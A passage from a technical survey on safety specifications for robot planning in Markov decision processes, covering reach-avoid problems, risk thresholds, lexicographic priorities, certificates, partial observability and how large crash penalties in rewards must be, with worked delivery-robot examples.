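V(s) is 0 if s is safe and 1 if it is not. The minimum picks the best action, and the maximum picks that action's worst possible outcome. As with the reach-avoid equations, the smallest solution is the right one.

Schmalz and Jain also show how to turn the problem of avoiding failure states into one of reaching a goal. They add an artificial goal g as a possible outcome of every action outside the failure states, and they make each failure state a sink. A policy is then certain to reach g if and only if it avoids every failure state in the original problem. This is because a policy that can fail may get stuck in a failure state, while one that cannot fail has a new chance of reaching g at every step. To conclude that the second policy will reach g, they assume fairness, which means that an action taken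 infinitely often in the same state must produce each of its outcomes infinitely often.

An ordinary goal-seeking planner can therefore enforce a safety requirement, provided that every way to miss the goal in the model is unsafe. In this construction, a fair run ends either in g or in a failure state, much as in *Frozen Lake*. Because g has replaced the original goal, the resulting policy is safe but may not achieve what was originally wanted.

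Schmalz and Jain compare three algorithms.

- Unsafety propagation works backwards from the failure states, much like the textbook pruning loop. Its running time is at worst linear in the number of transitions, but it ran out of memory on their benchmarks because it first has to list all the failure states. Binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing large sets, also grew too large after a few steps.
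- TarjanSafe, an earlier algorithm by Jain and colleagues, searches forwards from the state in question and stops as soon as it has found a safe policy. It is usually fast. But Schmalz and Jain construct a family of tasks with 2d + 2 states in which it has to follow 2^d paths. With d = 30, that is 62 states and more than a billion paths.
- Their own algorithm, iPI, starts from a candidate policy and changes it only as far as necessary when it discovers unsafe states. In the best case it is as fast as TarjanSafe, and in the worst case its running time is polynomial in the size of the state space.

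The benchmarks included stacking blocks, transporting packages and balancing a pendulum, with up to 80 integer variables per problem. iPI decided almost all cases within a second. Across all the benchmarks, its speed did not differ significantly from TarjanSafe's. It scaled exponentially better only for safe states in one domain, *Flappy Bird*, in which a bird has to fly through the same obstacle course forever. Schmalz and Jain had designed that domain to expose TarjanSafe's weakness, so the result confirms their worst-case analysis but doesn't show how often such cases come up in practice.

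### Requirements about risky situations

A designer may also want to keep a robot out of situations in which harm is likely, even if it hasn't happened yet. In *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli (2026) compute policies for such requirements, which they write in a safe fragment of PCTL, a logic in which one statement about probability can contain another. In their experiments, the robot should maximise its probability of always staying in states from which it has at least a 60% chance of avoiding the unsafe edges until it reaches the goal.

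The inner condition uses a "weak until", which also holds for a run that stays safe forever without reaching the goal. In this weak sense, "no crash until delivery" has probability 0.95 for the fast route, 1 for the careful route and 0.90 for the careless route. The weak until separates the careful route from the careless one, which the ordinary until could not do. But a robot that never leaves its base would also score 1.

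Limiting how often a system enters risky states can conflict with keeping harm rare, as Ohlmann and colleagues show with a small example. One action leads with equal probability to a harmless end or to a state where the chance of harm is 1/2, so its overall risk of harm is 1/4. Another leads to a harmless end with probability 2/3 and straight to harm with probability 1/3. Suppose the system must, with probability at least 7/12, never enter a state from which its chance of avoiding harm is below 7/12. The first action fails this requirement, despite its lower overall risk, because half of its runs pass through the risky state. The second meets it because only 1/3 of its runs enter a state below the threshold.

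The same thing happened in a seven-by-seven grid with a wall down the middle. The policy that best avoided high-risk states took the corridor on the right, but it had a higher average risk of reaching an unsafe edge than a policy that took the left corridor. A designer who cares mainly about the number of crashes should therefore limit the probability of a crash directly.

The algorithm finds such policies by attaching a set of promised probabilities to each state. The promises for the next states must average at least the promise for the current one. For example, a state with a promise of 0.75 may lead with equal probability to states with promises of 1 and 0.5. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that every policy the algorithm returns meets the requirement, and that it will find one if some policy meets every probability threshold by some margin. They tested it on two small grids, so its performance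 on larger problems is unknown.

### Certificates

A planning program may give a wrong result because it contains a bug or stops value iteration too early. A certificate is extra output that lets a simpler program check the result. For a "never" requirement, the safe region can serve as the certificate. The checker confirms that the region contains the starting state and no unsafe state, and that every action the policy may take there leads only to states in the region. This check takes one pass through the region and doesn't depend on how the planner found it.

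To show that a policy enters an unsafe state with probability at most x, one can assign each state a non-negative number that is at least 1 at every unsafe state and, at every other state, at least the expected number at the next step. The number at the starting state is then an upper bound on the risk. For route A, assigning 1 to the hazard, 0 to the goal and 0.2 to the start meets these conditions. Lowering the start's number to 0.1 would violate the last condition, because the expected number at the next step is 0.2.

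Proving a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal takes more work. If a robot waits at its base forever, a certificate could assign that state a success probability of 1, which would match the expected value at the next step, even though the robot never reaches the goal. The certificate must therefore also include evidence of progress towards the goal.

In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) developed certificates for all finite MDPs. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that a valid certificate guarantees the claimed result, and they supplied a formally verified checker. They also extended Storm to produce certificates and certified the reference results of a standard benchmark collection. The certificates cover reachability, so they also cover reach-avoid problems once the modeller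 has turned the unsafe states into sinks.

*Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties* (Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for computing a policy and its certificate together when the requirements apply to a whole swarm of robots. In its example, at least 90% of the swarm must reach a goal cell, and at most 10% may be in certain narrow cells at any one time. The second requirement differs from a 10% limit on each robot's chance of ever entering those cells, because the whole swarm could pass through them in small enough groups.

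For a single robot, a planner can solve reach-avoid problems in polynomial time. For distributions, Akshay and colleagues show that even deciding whether a given policy meets the requirement is as hard as the Skolem problem, an old number theory question that may have no general algorithm. They therefore search only for certificates built from linear inequalities. Their prototype solved several examples, including robot swarms on grids. However, the method may fail to find a certificate even when the policy meets the requirement.

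## How much risk to allow: hard limits, thresholds and priorities

If every useful policy carries some risk, a planner that deletes all risky actions leaves the robot with nothing useful to do. The designer then has to specify how much risk is acceptable and for what benefit. One way is to set a threshold, such as "maximise the probability of delivery, with a crash probability of at most 0.02". Another is to set a priority order, such as "minimise the crash probability, and among the policies that do so, maximise the probability of delivery".

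### A limit of 2%

Of the three routes, only the careful one meets the limit of 0.02 on its own. The robot can deliver more often by choosing at random, taking the fast route with probability 0.4 and the careful route with probability 0.6:

goal: 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.92,

crash: 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.02.

In 1,000 jobs this gives about 920 deliveries, 20 crashes and 60 returns to base, compared with 900 deliveries, no crashes and 100 returns if the robot always takes the careful route. For any limit δ up to 0.05, the best policy takes the fast route with probability 20δ and delivers with probability 0.90 + δ, so each extra delivery comes with one extra crash on average.

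A plot of goal probability against crash probability shows why the best policy randomises. Each of the three routes is a point, and random choices among them fill the triangle between those points. Without a crash limit, the best policy is the single route at the corner with the highest goal probability. A limit of 0.02 cuts off that corner, and the best remaining point lies partway along the edge between "careful" and "fast".

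Without a limit, the planner never needs to randomise. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) restates the classic result that an ordinary MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. A constrained MDP, which maximises one quantity while limiting others, may have no such policy. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as a study of one controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

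According to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), if there is a single limit, the starting state is fixed, and value and risk have the same discount factor, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions in that state. For K limits on long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves a similar bound of K states.

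The robot can also make its random choice once, before it sets off. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) shows that with K limits, a random choice among K + 1 complete plans is enough, even when positions and speeds vary continuously. It also proves that the gain from randomising equals the "duality gap", the difference between the value of the best single plan and the bound obtained by penalising risk. In the three-route example, a penalty of one delivery per crash gives a bound of 0.92, while the best single route within the limit gives 0.90. The paper's applications range from path planning to landing on Mars.

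### A linear programme over expected visits

With many states, a planner can't list every policy and compare the mixtures. It can instead solve a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. For each action a in each state s that is not a sink, the variable y(s, a) is the expected number of times that the robot takes a in s during a run. The programme is:

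maximise Σ P(goal | s, a) y(s, a)

subject to Σ P(crash | s, a) y(s, a) ≤ 0.02,

Σ over a of y(s, a) = α(s) + Σ P(s | s′, a′) y(s′, a′) for every s,

y(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here α(s) is the probability that the run starts in s. The equation means that the robot leaves a state as often as it starts there or enters it. The first two lines count arrivals in a sink. A run can arrive in a sink only once, so the expected number of arrivals equals the probability of ending there.

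In the three-route example, the robot is in the starting state exactly once, so the variables f, c and l for the fast, careful and careless routes add up to 1. The programme maximises 0.95f + 0.90c + 0.90l subject to 0.05f + 0.10l ≤ 0.02, and the solution is f = 0.4, c = 0.6 and l = 0. In general, the policy takes action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of the variables for s. For example, if the robot is in a corridor three times on average in the solution and turns left there once on average, the policy turns left there with probability 1/3.

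*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) uses this kind of programme to decide whether one policy can meet several probability thresholds at once. Its thresholds are all lower bounds, so "crash with probability at most 0.02" becomes "avoid the crash with probability at least 0.98". The paper proves that, if all the target states are sinks, the programme has a solution exactly when some policy meets the thresholds, even counting policies that use the whole history. In this case, a policy that may randomise gains nothing from remembering the past. For more complicated temporal properties, a policy may need both memory and randomness.

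The expected number of visits is infinite if the robot may drive in circles for ever, so Etessami and colleagues first remove the states from which no target is reachable. Discounting also avoids this problem. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) follows Altman in using the expected discounted time spent on each state and action.

### Risk concentrated in rare situations

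The randomised policy has a crash probability of 0.02 only before the robot makes its random choice. If the robot chooses the fast route, the probability rises to 0.05.

A limit on the whole run can also allow a high risk in a rare situation. Suppose the lift is out of order in 10% of jobs, and the robot then takes the stairs and crashes there 20% of the time. If it never crashes otherwise, its overall crash probability is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which meets the limit. A planner that started at the foot of the stairs with the same limit would reject the climb, because the crash probability from there is 0.2.

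The policy therefore violates Bellman's principle of optimality, under which an optimal policy remains optimal from whatever state the system has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that with limits on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate this principle. Limits that apply to each run avoid the problem.

Another remedy is to impose the limit again after every history, as *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) does. Randomising then has no advantage. A policy that randomises after some history is a mixture of policies that each take a definite action there. Each of these policies must meet the limit by itself, because the histories that follow different actions never overlap. The best of them is at least as good as their average, so the planner can use that one alone. In the three-route example, the robot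 would always take the careful route, with about 20 fewer deliveries and 20 fewer crashes per 1,000 jobs than when the limit applies to the run as a whole.

### Priority orders and standing still

A priority order, also called a lexicographic order, ranks policies by one criterion and uses the next only to break ties. If minimising crash probability comes first and maximising delivery probability second, the planner chooses the careful route. It does so even if the robot can stay at its base, because staying has the same crash probability and a lower delivery probability.

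If safety ranks strictly above reaching the goal, a system stands still whenever inaction is harmless and every way to the goal carries some risk, however small. For example, a robot whose only safe route closes stays at its base for good. Under a safety requirement alone, standing still is acceptable even when a safe route is open.

The table compares the specifications when the robot may stay at its base. Each entry gives the policy, then its delivery and crash probabilities.

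| Specification | Careful route open | Careful route closed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise deliveries | Fast: 0.95, 0.05 | Fast: 0.95, 0.05 |
| Crash at most 0.02, then maximise deliveries | 40% fast, 60% careful: 0.92, 0.02 | 40% fast, 60% stay: 0.38, 0.02 |
| Fewest crashes first, then most deliveries | Careful: 0.90, 0 | Stay: 0, 0 |

With the careful route closed, the robot meets the threshold by turning down 60% of its jobs at random, and 380 of every 1,000 parcels arrive. The designer could also require a delivery probability of at least 0.5, which rules out standing still. Here, no policy could meet both requirements, and the planner would report that.

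*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* remarks that "in general, one is not interested in policies with minimum risk". In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado (2017) make a more precise objection to the strict priority proposed by Kolobov and colleagues and by Teichteil-Königsbuch, which puts goal probability first and cost second. Freire and Delgado prove that, under this order, an arbitrarily small gain in the probability of success can justify an arbitrarily large increase in cost.

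In their example, a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall can walk some distance upstream and swim, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge and cross without risk. Each attempt to swim forward succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the current carries the swimmer one square towards the waterfall. If the crossing takes four successful attempts and the person enters the water 20 squares above the waterfall, the chance of drowning is about one in 100 billion, but the strict order still selects the bridge.

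The same argument applies when avoiding crashes takes strict priority over making deliveries. A route that crashes once in a billion jobs and delivers in 99% of them then ranks below one that never crashes and delivers in 1%.

Freire and Delgado propose to score each run by a utility instead. A run with total cost C scores u(C), which falls as the cost rises but stays between fixed bounds, plus a bonus K if it reaches the goal. If K is larger than the distance between the bounds, every run that reaches the goal scores higher than every run that doesn't. A policy that is slightly less likely to reach the goal can still have a higher average score than another if its costs are much lower. With bounds one unit apart, this is possible only if its goal probability is more than K/(K + 1) times the other's. That fraction is half for K = 1 and about 98.9% for K = 89, so a designer can choose K by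 deciding the largest acceptable loss of goal probability. The drawback is that the best action now depends on the cost so far, which the planner has to add to the state.

The objection is strongest when the difference in risk is tiny. In the river example the only failure is drowning, and many people would walk 10 kilometres to avoid a 1% chance of that. Strict orders also have practical advantages:

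- They need no threshold, and they still rank the options when no policy meets one. If the careful route is closed and the robot has to set off, a limit of 0.02 is unachievable, but the order selects the fast route over the careless one.
- They need no randomness. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) proves that, even against an opponent, some optimal strategy is deterministic and has to remember only which objectives the run has already met or violated.
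- A mistake in the second objective cannot cause crashes. However much a designer overvalues deliveries, the planner considers them only among the policies with the fewest crashes.

A compromise is to allow a failure probability of up to ε and then minimise cost. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* does this because minimising failure first can give an "overly conservative" policy. The optimal policy is again a random choice among deterministic ones. But a return to base still counts as a failure, so with ε = 0.08 the fast route would qualify and the careful route would not. To limit harm, the designer has to apply ε only to the probability of a crash.

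### One demand on every run, thresholds for the rest

A designer may want a guarantee about every possible run as well as limits on probabilities. For example, every job must eventually end, the robot must deliver with probability at least 0.90, and it must either deliver or return to base with probability at least 0.98. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024) study such combinations in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives*. Their "sure" requirement must hold even on runs with probability zero, and the probability thresholds apply to reaching given sinks.

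They illustrate this with a game show in which a contestant can win a bike, a surfboard or both. The contestant picks one of two pairs of dice, then rolls either die from that pair.

- In the first pair, the red die shows "repeat" on three faces, the bike on two and both prizes on one. The green die always shows the surfboard.
- In the second pair, the red die shows "repeat" on three faces, the surfboard on two and both prizes on one. The green die shows the bike, the surfboard and both prizes on two faces each.

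If the die shows "repeat", the contestant may roll again, but because the show is live, they must set a maximum number of red rolls in advance. Without that rule, rolling the first red die until it stops would win the bike with probability 1 and the surfboard with probability 1/3. The rule forbids this strategy because the die could show "repeat" forever, although the probability of that is zero.

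A strict priority order works badly under the rule. If the bike has priority, no best policy exists, because stopping after k red rolls wins the bike with probability 1 − 1/2^k and one more roll always raises that probability. If the surfboard has priority, the best policy is to take the first pair and roll the green die, which always wins the surfboard and never the bike. A contestant who takes the second pair, rolls red up to ten times and then rolls green would win the surfboard with probability 0.9997 and the bike with probability about 1/3. The strict order ranks this policy lower because its probability of winning the surfboard is 0.0003 smaller.

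Thresholds are easier to combine with the sure requirement if they are strict, as in "bike with probability above 1/2 and surfboard above 1/6". The planner first finds a policy that meets the thresholds, ignoring the sure requirement. The contestant follows this policy for enough rounds, then switches to one that is certain to end the game. Switching lowers the probabilities slightly, but if it happens late enough, they stay above the thresholds. In this example, rolling the first red die at most twice and then the green one gives a probability of 3/4 for the bike and 1/2 for the surfboard.

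An "at least" threshold may lie exactly on the limit of what is possible, which leaves no room to switch. "Bike with probability 1 and surfboard with at least 1/3" is achievable without the live-television rule but not with it. Berthon and colleagues also give an algorithm for such thresholds, whose running time is exponential in the size of the model.

### When the robot cannot tell whether it has crashed

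So far the robot has always known its state. In a partially observable MDP it receives only observations, from which it computes a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. A risk limit can then apply to the risk averaged over all observations or to the risk under the belief after each one.

*Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) takes the second option. In its example, a kitchen robot must get hold of a cup with probability above 0.8 while keeping the probability of a collision below 0.2. The states are ready, collision and cup in hand, and the robot can reach with either hand. The left hand succeeds with probability 0.90 and causes a collision with probability 0.10. The right hand succeeds with probability 0.85, causes a collision with probability 0.10, and leaves the robot in the ready state with probability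 0.05.

Both hands satisfy a limit on expected cost, since 0.10 is below 0.2, so the planner selects the left hand because it succeeds more often. But after reaching with the left hand, the robot may see no cup in it. The estimated probability of collision then rises to 0.28 and that of success falls to 0.72, which breaks both limits. (This follows from Bayes' rule if "no cup" is 3.5 times as likely after a collision as after a success.) Wang and colleagues require a policy to meet the limits after every possible sequence of observations, and only reaching with the right hand does.

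They conclude that their formulation can give a better guarantee of both safety and reachability. It is stricter in that keeping the collision probability below 0.2 after every observation also keeps the average below 0.2. In their own example, however, the stricter condition doesn't reduce the number of collisions. A single attempt causes a collision with probability 0.10 with either hand. Even if the robot always knew when it was still in the ready state and tried again, the right hand would succeed with probability 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895, and collide with probability about 0.105. Both figures are worse than the left hand's. The conflict resembles the one Ohlmann and colleagues found between avoiding risky states and keeping harm rare. Using the right hand prevents situations in which the robot has strong evidence of a collision. That is valuable if carrying on after an unnoticed collision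 would do more damage, which the three-state model leaves out.

Partial observation also makes planning much harder. No algorithm can decide in general whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability, so Wang and colleagues limit the number of steps. In a simulated kitchen with 24 cells and a limit of 20 steps, their method checked about 120 candidate plans in the largest test, while an exhaustive search would have to consider roughly 10^21. Its running time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles.

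### Who sets the limit, and over how many runs

A planner can compute which combinations of delivery and crash probability are achievable, but the model doesn't determine which one to choose. Etessami and colleagues show how to approximate the curve of best combinations in polynomial time, although the exact curve can have too many corners to list. For the three routes, the curve is a straight line from a delivery probability of 0.90 with no crash risk to a delivery probability of 0.95 with a crash probability of 0.05. Choosing a point on it means deciding how much crash risk to accept for a higher chance of delivery.

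Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, treat this kind of choice as the user's. They distinguish paths that always reach the goal and enter as few unwanted regions as possible from paths that avoid certain regions entirely, even if that means missing the goal, and describe the two as "different user priorities". Leaving the choice to the user is reasonable if the user also bears the harm. But a delivery robot that falls down a staircase may injure a bystander, and the customer and the operator both have reason to prefer a higher risk limit than the bystander would. There is a strong case for giving the people exposed to the risk, or a body that answers to them, a say in setting the limit.

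The people who set the limit may also be unsure of it. For this case, *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) defines a pessimistic problem, which uses the strictest plausible limit, and an optimistic one, which uses the loosest. If the acceptable crash probability lies between 0.01 and 0.03, the pessimistic policy takes the fast route in 20% of jobs and delivers with probability 0.91, while the optimistic policy takes it in 60% and delivers with probability 0.93.

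Whoever sets the risk limit also has to decide what period it covers. If each run has a crash probability of 0.02 and runs are independent, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, in ten runs and about 87% in 100 runs. To keep the chance of any crash at 2%, the limit per run has to be about 0.002 for ten runs and about 0.00002 for 1,000 runs. With the careful route closed, a robot under the 1,000-run limit would accept only about four jobs in 10,000.

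A limit per run also doesn't determine how crashes cluster. If the robot chooses its route separately for each job, the chance of at least one crash in ten jobs is the 18% just calculated. If it chooses once and uses that route for all ten, the chance falls to 0.4 × (1 − 0.95^10), or about 16%. If the operator replaces the robot after each crash, the expected number of crashes is 0.2 in both cases, so the second policy's crashes are concentrated in fewer batches.

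## Writing the requirement as a reward: how large a penalty must be

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single reward and have no input for a limit on crashes, so the designer has to express the safety requirement as a penalty for entering an unsafe state. If the penalty is too small, the best policy still takes risks that the designer meant to rule out. The smallest sufficient penalty depends on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the length of the task, and a designer who needs reinforcement learning usually doesn't know the transition probabilities.

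### The price of a crash

Suppose a delivery earns 1, a return to base earns 0, a crash earns −c, and there is no discounting. The expected returns of the three routes are

fast: 0.95 − 0.05c,

careful: 0.90,

careless: 0.90 − 0.10c.

Any positive c ranks the careful route above the careless one. (The dead-end penalty of Kolobov and colleagues couldn't do this because a return to base incurred it too.) But the careful route beats the fast one only if c is greater than 1. In general, a safer policy with a lower goal probability beats a riskier one only if

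c > (difference in goal probability) / (difference in crash probability).

For the careful and fast routes, this is 0.05/0.05 = 1. If the fast route crashed in one run in 1,000 and still delivered in 95%, c would have to be greater than 50, and at one crash in a million runs, greater than 50,000. A planner that deletes risky actions would reject the fast route in all these cases, but no single value of c is large enough to rule it out at every nonzero crash rate.

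The penalty c is the number of deliveries that would offset one crash. With c = 5, the designer accepts one more crash if it brings more than five more deliveries. If the careful route closes and the robot may stay at its base, it still takes the fast route unless c is greater than 19, because the fast route's expected reward, 0.95 − 0.05c, is zero at c = 19. So for any c between 1 and 19, the robot takes the careful route when it is open and the fast route when it isn't, which is what some operators would want.

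However, a penalty cannot replace a limit on the crash probability. With a limit of 0.02, the best policy was a random mixture that took the fast route 40% of the time and the careful route 60% of the time. The mixture's return is the weighted average of the two routes' returns, so it can never be higher than both, and no value of the penalty c makes the mixture the only optimum. At c = 1 all three policies earn 0.90, and a learner may return any of them, including the fast route with its crash probability of 0.05. As c rises past 1, the crash probability of the best policy jumps from 0.05 to 0, so a designer who adjusts c by trial and error will never find a setting that reliably gives 0.02.

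Penalties have one advantage over the reach-avoid objective when the robot can leave the hazard. Under that objective, a robot that has entered the loading bay has already failed, and nothing it does afterwards changes the result. A penalty of c for every step in the bay still gives it a reason to leave quickly and not go back. But such a penalty controls the expected number of steps in the bay, not the probability of entering it. One run with ten steps there receives the same total penalty as ten runs with one step each.

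### Discounting favours short, risky routes

As in the four-state example, discounting can make a learner with a goal-only reward prefer a risky route to a safe one. Take a short route that reaches the goal in 3 steps with probability 0.95 and otherwise ends in a crash, and a long route that always reaches it in 8 steps. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, the returns are

short: 0.95 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.693,

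long: 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430.

The learner takes the short route, although maximising the probability of F goal would select the long one. Discounting by 0.9 has the same effect on the expected return as a 10% chance, at every step, that the run ends without reward. Over the five extra steps, this gives a 41% chance of losing the reward, which outweighs a 5% chance of a crash. The learner prefers the long route only if γ⁵ is greater than 0.95, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.99.

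A crash penalty c can also reverse the order, but discounting shrinks the penalty too, so later harm requires a larger one. c has to be greater than about 7.2 if the crash comes at step 3, and greater than about 43 if the shortcut damages the battery and the resulting fire starts at step 20.

When the discount applies to costs, it can have the opposite effect and make an agent put off its task. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, give an example with two states. In the first, the agent can wait at no cost or pay 1 to move to the target. It must reach the target with probability 1, and among the policies that do so, it should have the lowest expected discounted cost. If it moves with probability δ at each step, its expected cost is

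δ / (1 − β(1 − δ)),

where β is the discount factor. For β = 0.9, this is 1 if the agent moves at once, about 0.53 for δ = 0.1 and about 0.09 for δ = 0.01. A smaller δ is always cheaper, but an agent with δ = 0 never arrives. The problem therefore has no best policy, only policies that delay longer and longer. Savas and colleagues point out that this can happen even if waiting has a cost, provided that the discount factor is small enough.

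### Step costs can make an unsafe sink attractive

Designers often penalise each step slightly so that the system reaches the goal quickly. But entering an unsafe sink ends the run, so it also stops these penalties. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a four-state "chain-walk" in which every move has a penalty of 1. In the deterministic version, one action takes the agent from the start straight to the unsafe sink, while the other takes it to the goal in two moves. If the move into the sink also has a penalty of 1, the total penalty is 1 for entering the sink and 2 for reaching the goal, so the best policy is to enter the sink. Going to the goal becomes the best policy only when the penalty for entering the sink is greater than 2.

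The required penalty grows with the length of the task. If the last move to the goal succeeded in only 1% of attempts, the agent would need 100 attempts on average. The safe route would then take 101 steps on average, and a penalty below 101 would make the sink the better option.

A reward for every step before a failure discourages failure even if the designer adds no safety penalty. The standard reward for *Hopper*, a simulated one-legged robot, includes an "alive bonus" of this kind for each step before it falls. An experimenter testing a safety method therefore has to check that the task reward doesn't already discourage the unsafe behaviour.

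### Harm within a known number of steps

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive a sufficient penalty from a limit on how long after a mistake the harm can occur. In their example, a car is heading towards a pedestrian too fast to stop in time. It hasn't hit anyone yet, but no action can now prevent the collision. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable, and assume that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps, whatever the agent does. For the car, H is roughly the time it needs to brake to a halt.

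They also assume that actions have no random outcomes and that each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max. They turn every unsafe state into a sink where the agent receives −C at each step for ever. An action is unsafe if it leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state. At best, the agent then collects r_max for H steps before the penalties start, so the return is at most

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

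After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever, so even in the worst case it can collect r_min at every step, for a return of r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is better if this exceeds the first expression, which means that

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 100, γ^H is about 0.366, so C must be greater than about 1.73. The penalty applies at every step after the violation, so at this threshold its discounted total at the moment of the violation is 1.73/(1 − 0.99), or about 173. Discounted back a further 100 steps, the total is about 63, which equals the most discounted reward the agent could have collected in those 100 steps.

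The required penalty rises steeply with H. With the same rewards and discount factor, it is about 0.11 per step for H = 10 and about 23,000 per step for H = 1,000. A lower discount factor also raises the required penalty, which is about 37,600 per step for γ = 0.9 and H = 100.

The penalty would have to be larger if outcomes were random. Suppose a risky action leads to a crash with probability 0.05 and otherwise earns 1 per step forever, while a safe action earns 0. The agent receives the penalty in only one run in 20, so the penalty C has to exceed about 19 for the safe action to be better. The formula for H = 1 would give about 0.01, because it assumes that an unsafe action always ends in harm.

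Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. It learns several models of the environment, uses them to simulate H steps, and applies the penalty to violations in both simulated and real runs. It calculates C from the rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated walking and running robots, including *Hopper*, from which they removed the alive bonus. With H = 10 and γ = 0.99, its returns were comparable to those of several algorithms that learn without a model, and it had far fewer violations.

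Their guarantee for learned models does not fully cover the algorithm they tested. It assumes that the true next state is always among the models' predictions and that the learner plans for the worst of them. But in the experiments the learner averaged over the models, because planning for the worst made it too cautious. The results are therefore evidence that the penalty works in practice on these robots, which fall soon after losing balance.

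### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues looked for a penalty that also works when actions have random outcomes. They consider runs without discounting that end in either a safe or an unsafe sink, and they call a policy safe if it has the lowest possible probability of ending in an unsafe one, from every state. Their "Minmax penalty" depends on two properties of the environment:

- The diameter D is the longest expected time to reach a sink, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to reach one.
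- The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of different policies, take the largest difference, over all starting states, in their probability of ending safely. C is the smallest of these values over all pairs. (It has nothing to do with the penalty C of Thomas and colleagues.)

If the ordinary rewards lie between R_MIN and R_MAX, the reward for entering an unsafe sink should be just below

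min{ R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) D/C }.

The formula divides the largest possible gain by the smallest possible increase in risk. If the range of rewards includes 0, one policy can earn at most D(R_MAX − R_MIN) more than another from ordinary rewards. An unsafe policy's crash probability is at least C higher than a safe policy's from some starting state. A penalty larger than D(R_MAX − R_MIN)/C therefore lowers the unsafe policy's expected reward from that state by more than it could have gained.

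For the three routes, D is 1 if each route counts as a single action, and C is 0.05, the difference in crash probability between the fast route and either of the others. With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives a penalty of 20. A penalty just above 1 was enough earlier, when every delivery earned 1, but the formula has to cover every task reward in the range. If deliveries earned 1 on the fast route and 0 on the careful one, the penalty would have to be greater than 19.

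Calculating D and C directly would require knowing how every policy behaves from every state, so the learning algorithm of Nangue Tasse and colleagues uses a rough substitute. It records the lowest and highest values among the rewards and the learner's estimates of how good each state is. The penalty is the lowest value minus the highest, or the lowest reward if that is worse, and it replaces the reward whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. This amounts to setting C to 1, which is correct only if the environment has no randomness. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that in a random environment the penalty will still grow, because each accidental failure lowers the estimates.

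The learned penalty doesn't always grow enough. On the three routes, with a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else, the highest value is 1. The lowest stays at 0, because the starting state is worth well over 0 even with occasional crashes. The learned penalty is therefore 1, the value at which the fast and careful routes tie. If the fast route crashed in 4% of runs and returned to base in another 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 1.25 for the careful route to score higher, so the learner would settle on the fast route even though the careful one never crashes.

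In other environments, a larger penalty can lower the value of the worst state, which raises the penalty further. Suppose the best state is worth 1, and from the worst state the agent crashes with probability q and otherwise earns nothing. The worst state is then worth −qc, so the penalty c settles where c = 1 + qc, which gives c = 1/(1 − q). This is 2 for q = 0.5 and 100 for q = 0.99. If a crash is certain from some state, as on the polished ramp above the stairs, the penalty never settles at a finite value. The penalty also never shrinks, because the algorithm keeps the lowest estimate it has ever recorded.

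### Results in a gridworld and in Safety Gym

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the algorithm in a small grid where an agent must walk around a wall to a goal without stepping into lava. The goal earned 1 and each step cost 0.1. In the basic version, a random action replaced the agent's choice with probability 0.25. They compared fixed penalties between 0 and 5 with the learned one, in runs of 10,000 episodes each. Small penalties led to policies that ended episodes early in the lava, while large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty gave a good balance between avoiding the lava and learning quickly.

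They also varied the probability of a random action from 0 to 0.5. With more randomness, the algorithm learned a larger penalty and the agent took longer, safer paths. The failure rate rose anyway, because the agent started next to the lava and no policy could fully control where it went.

A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A robot had to drive to a goal among hazards, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the task so that touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. They added the learned penalty to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared this with plain TRPO, a version of TRPO that adjusts a penalty during training to meet a cost limit, and CPO, which is designed to keep every update within the limit. They set the limit to 0.

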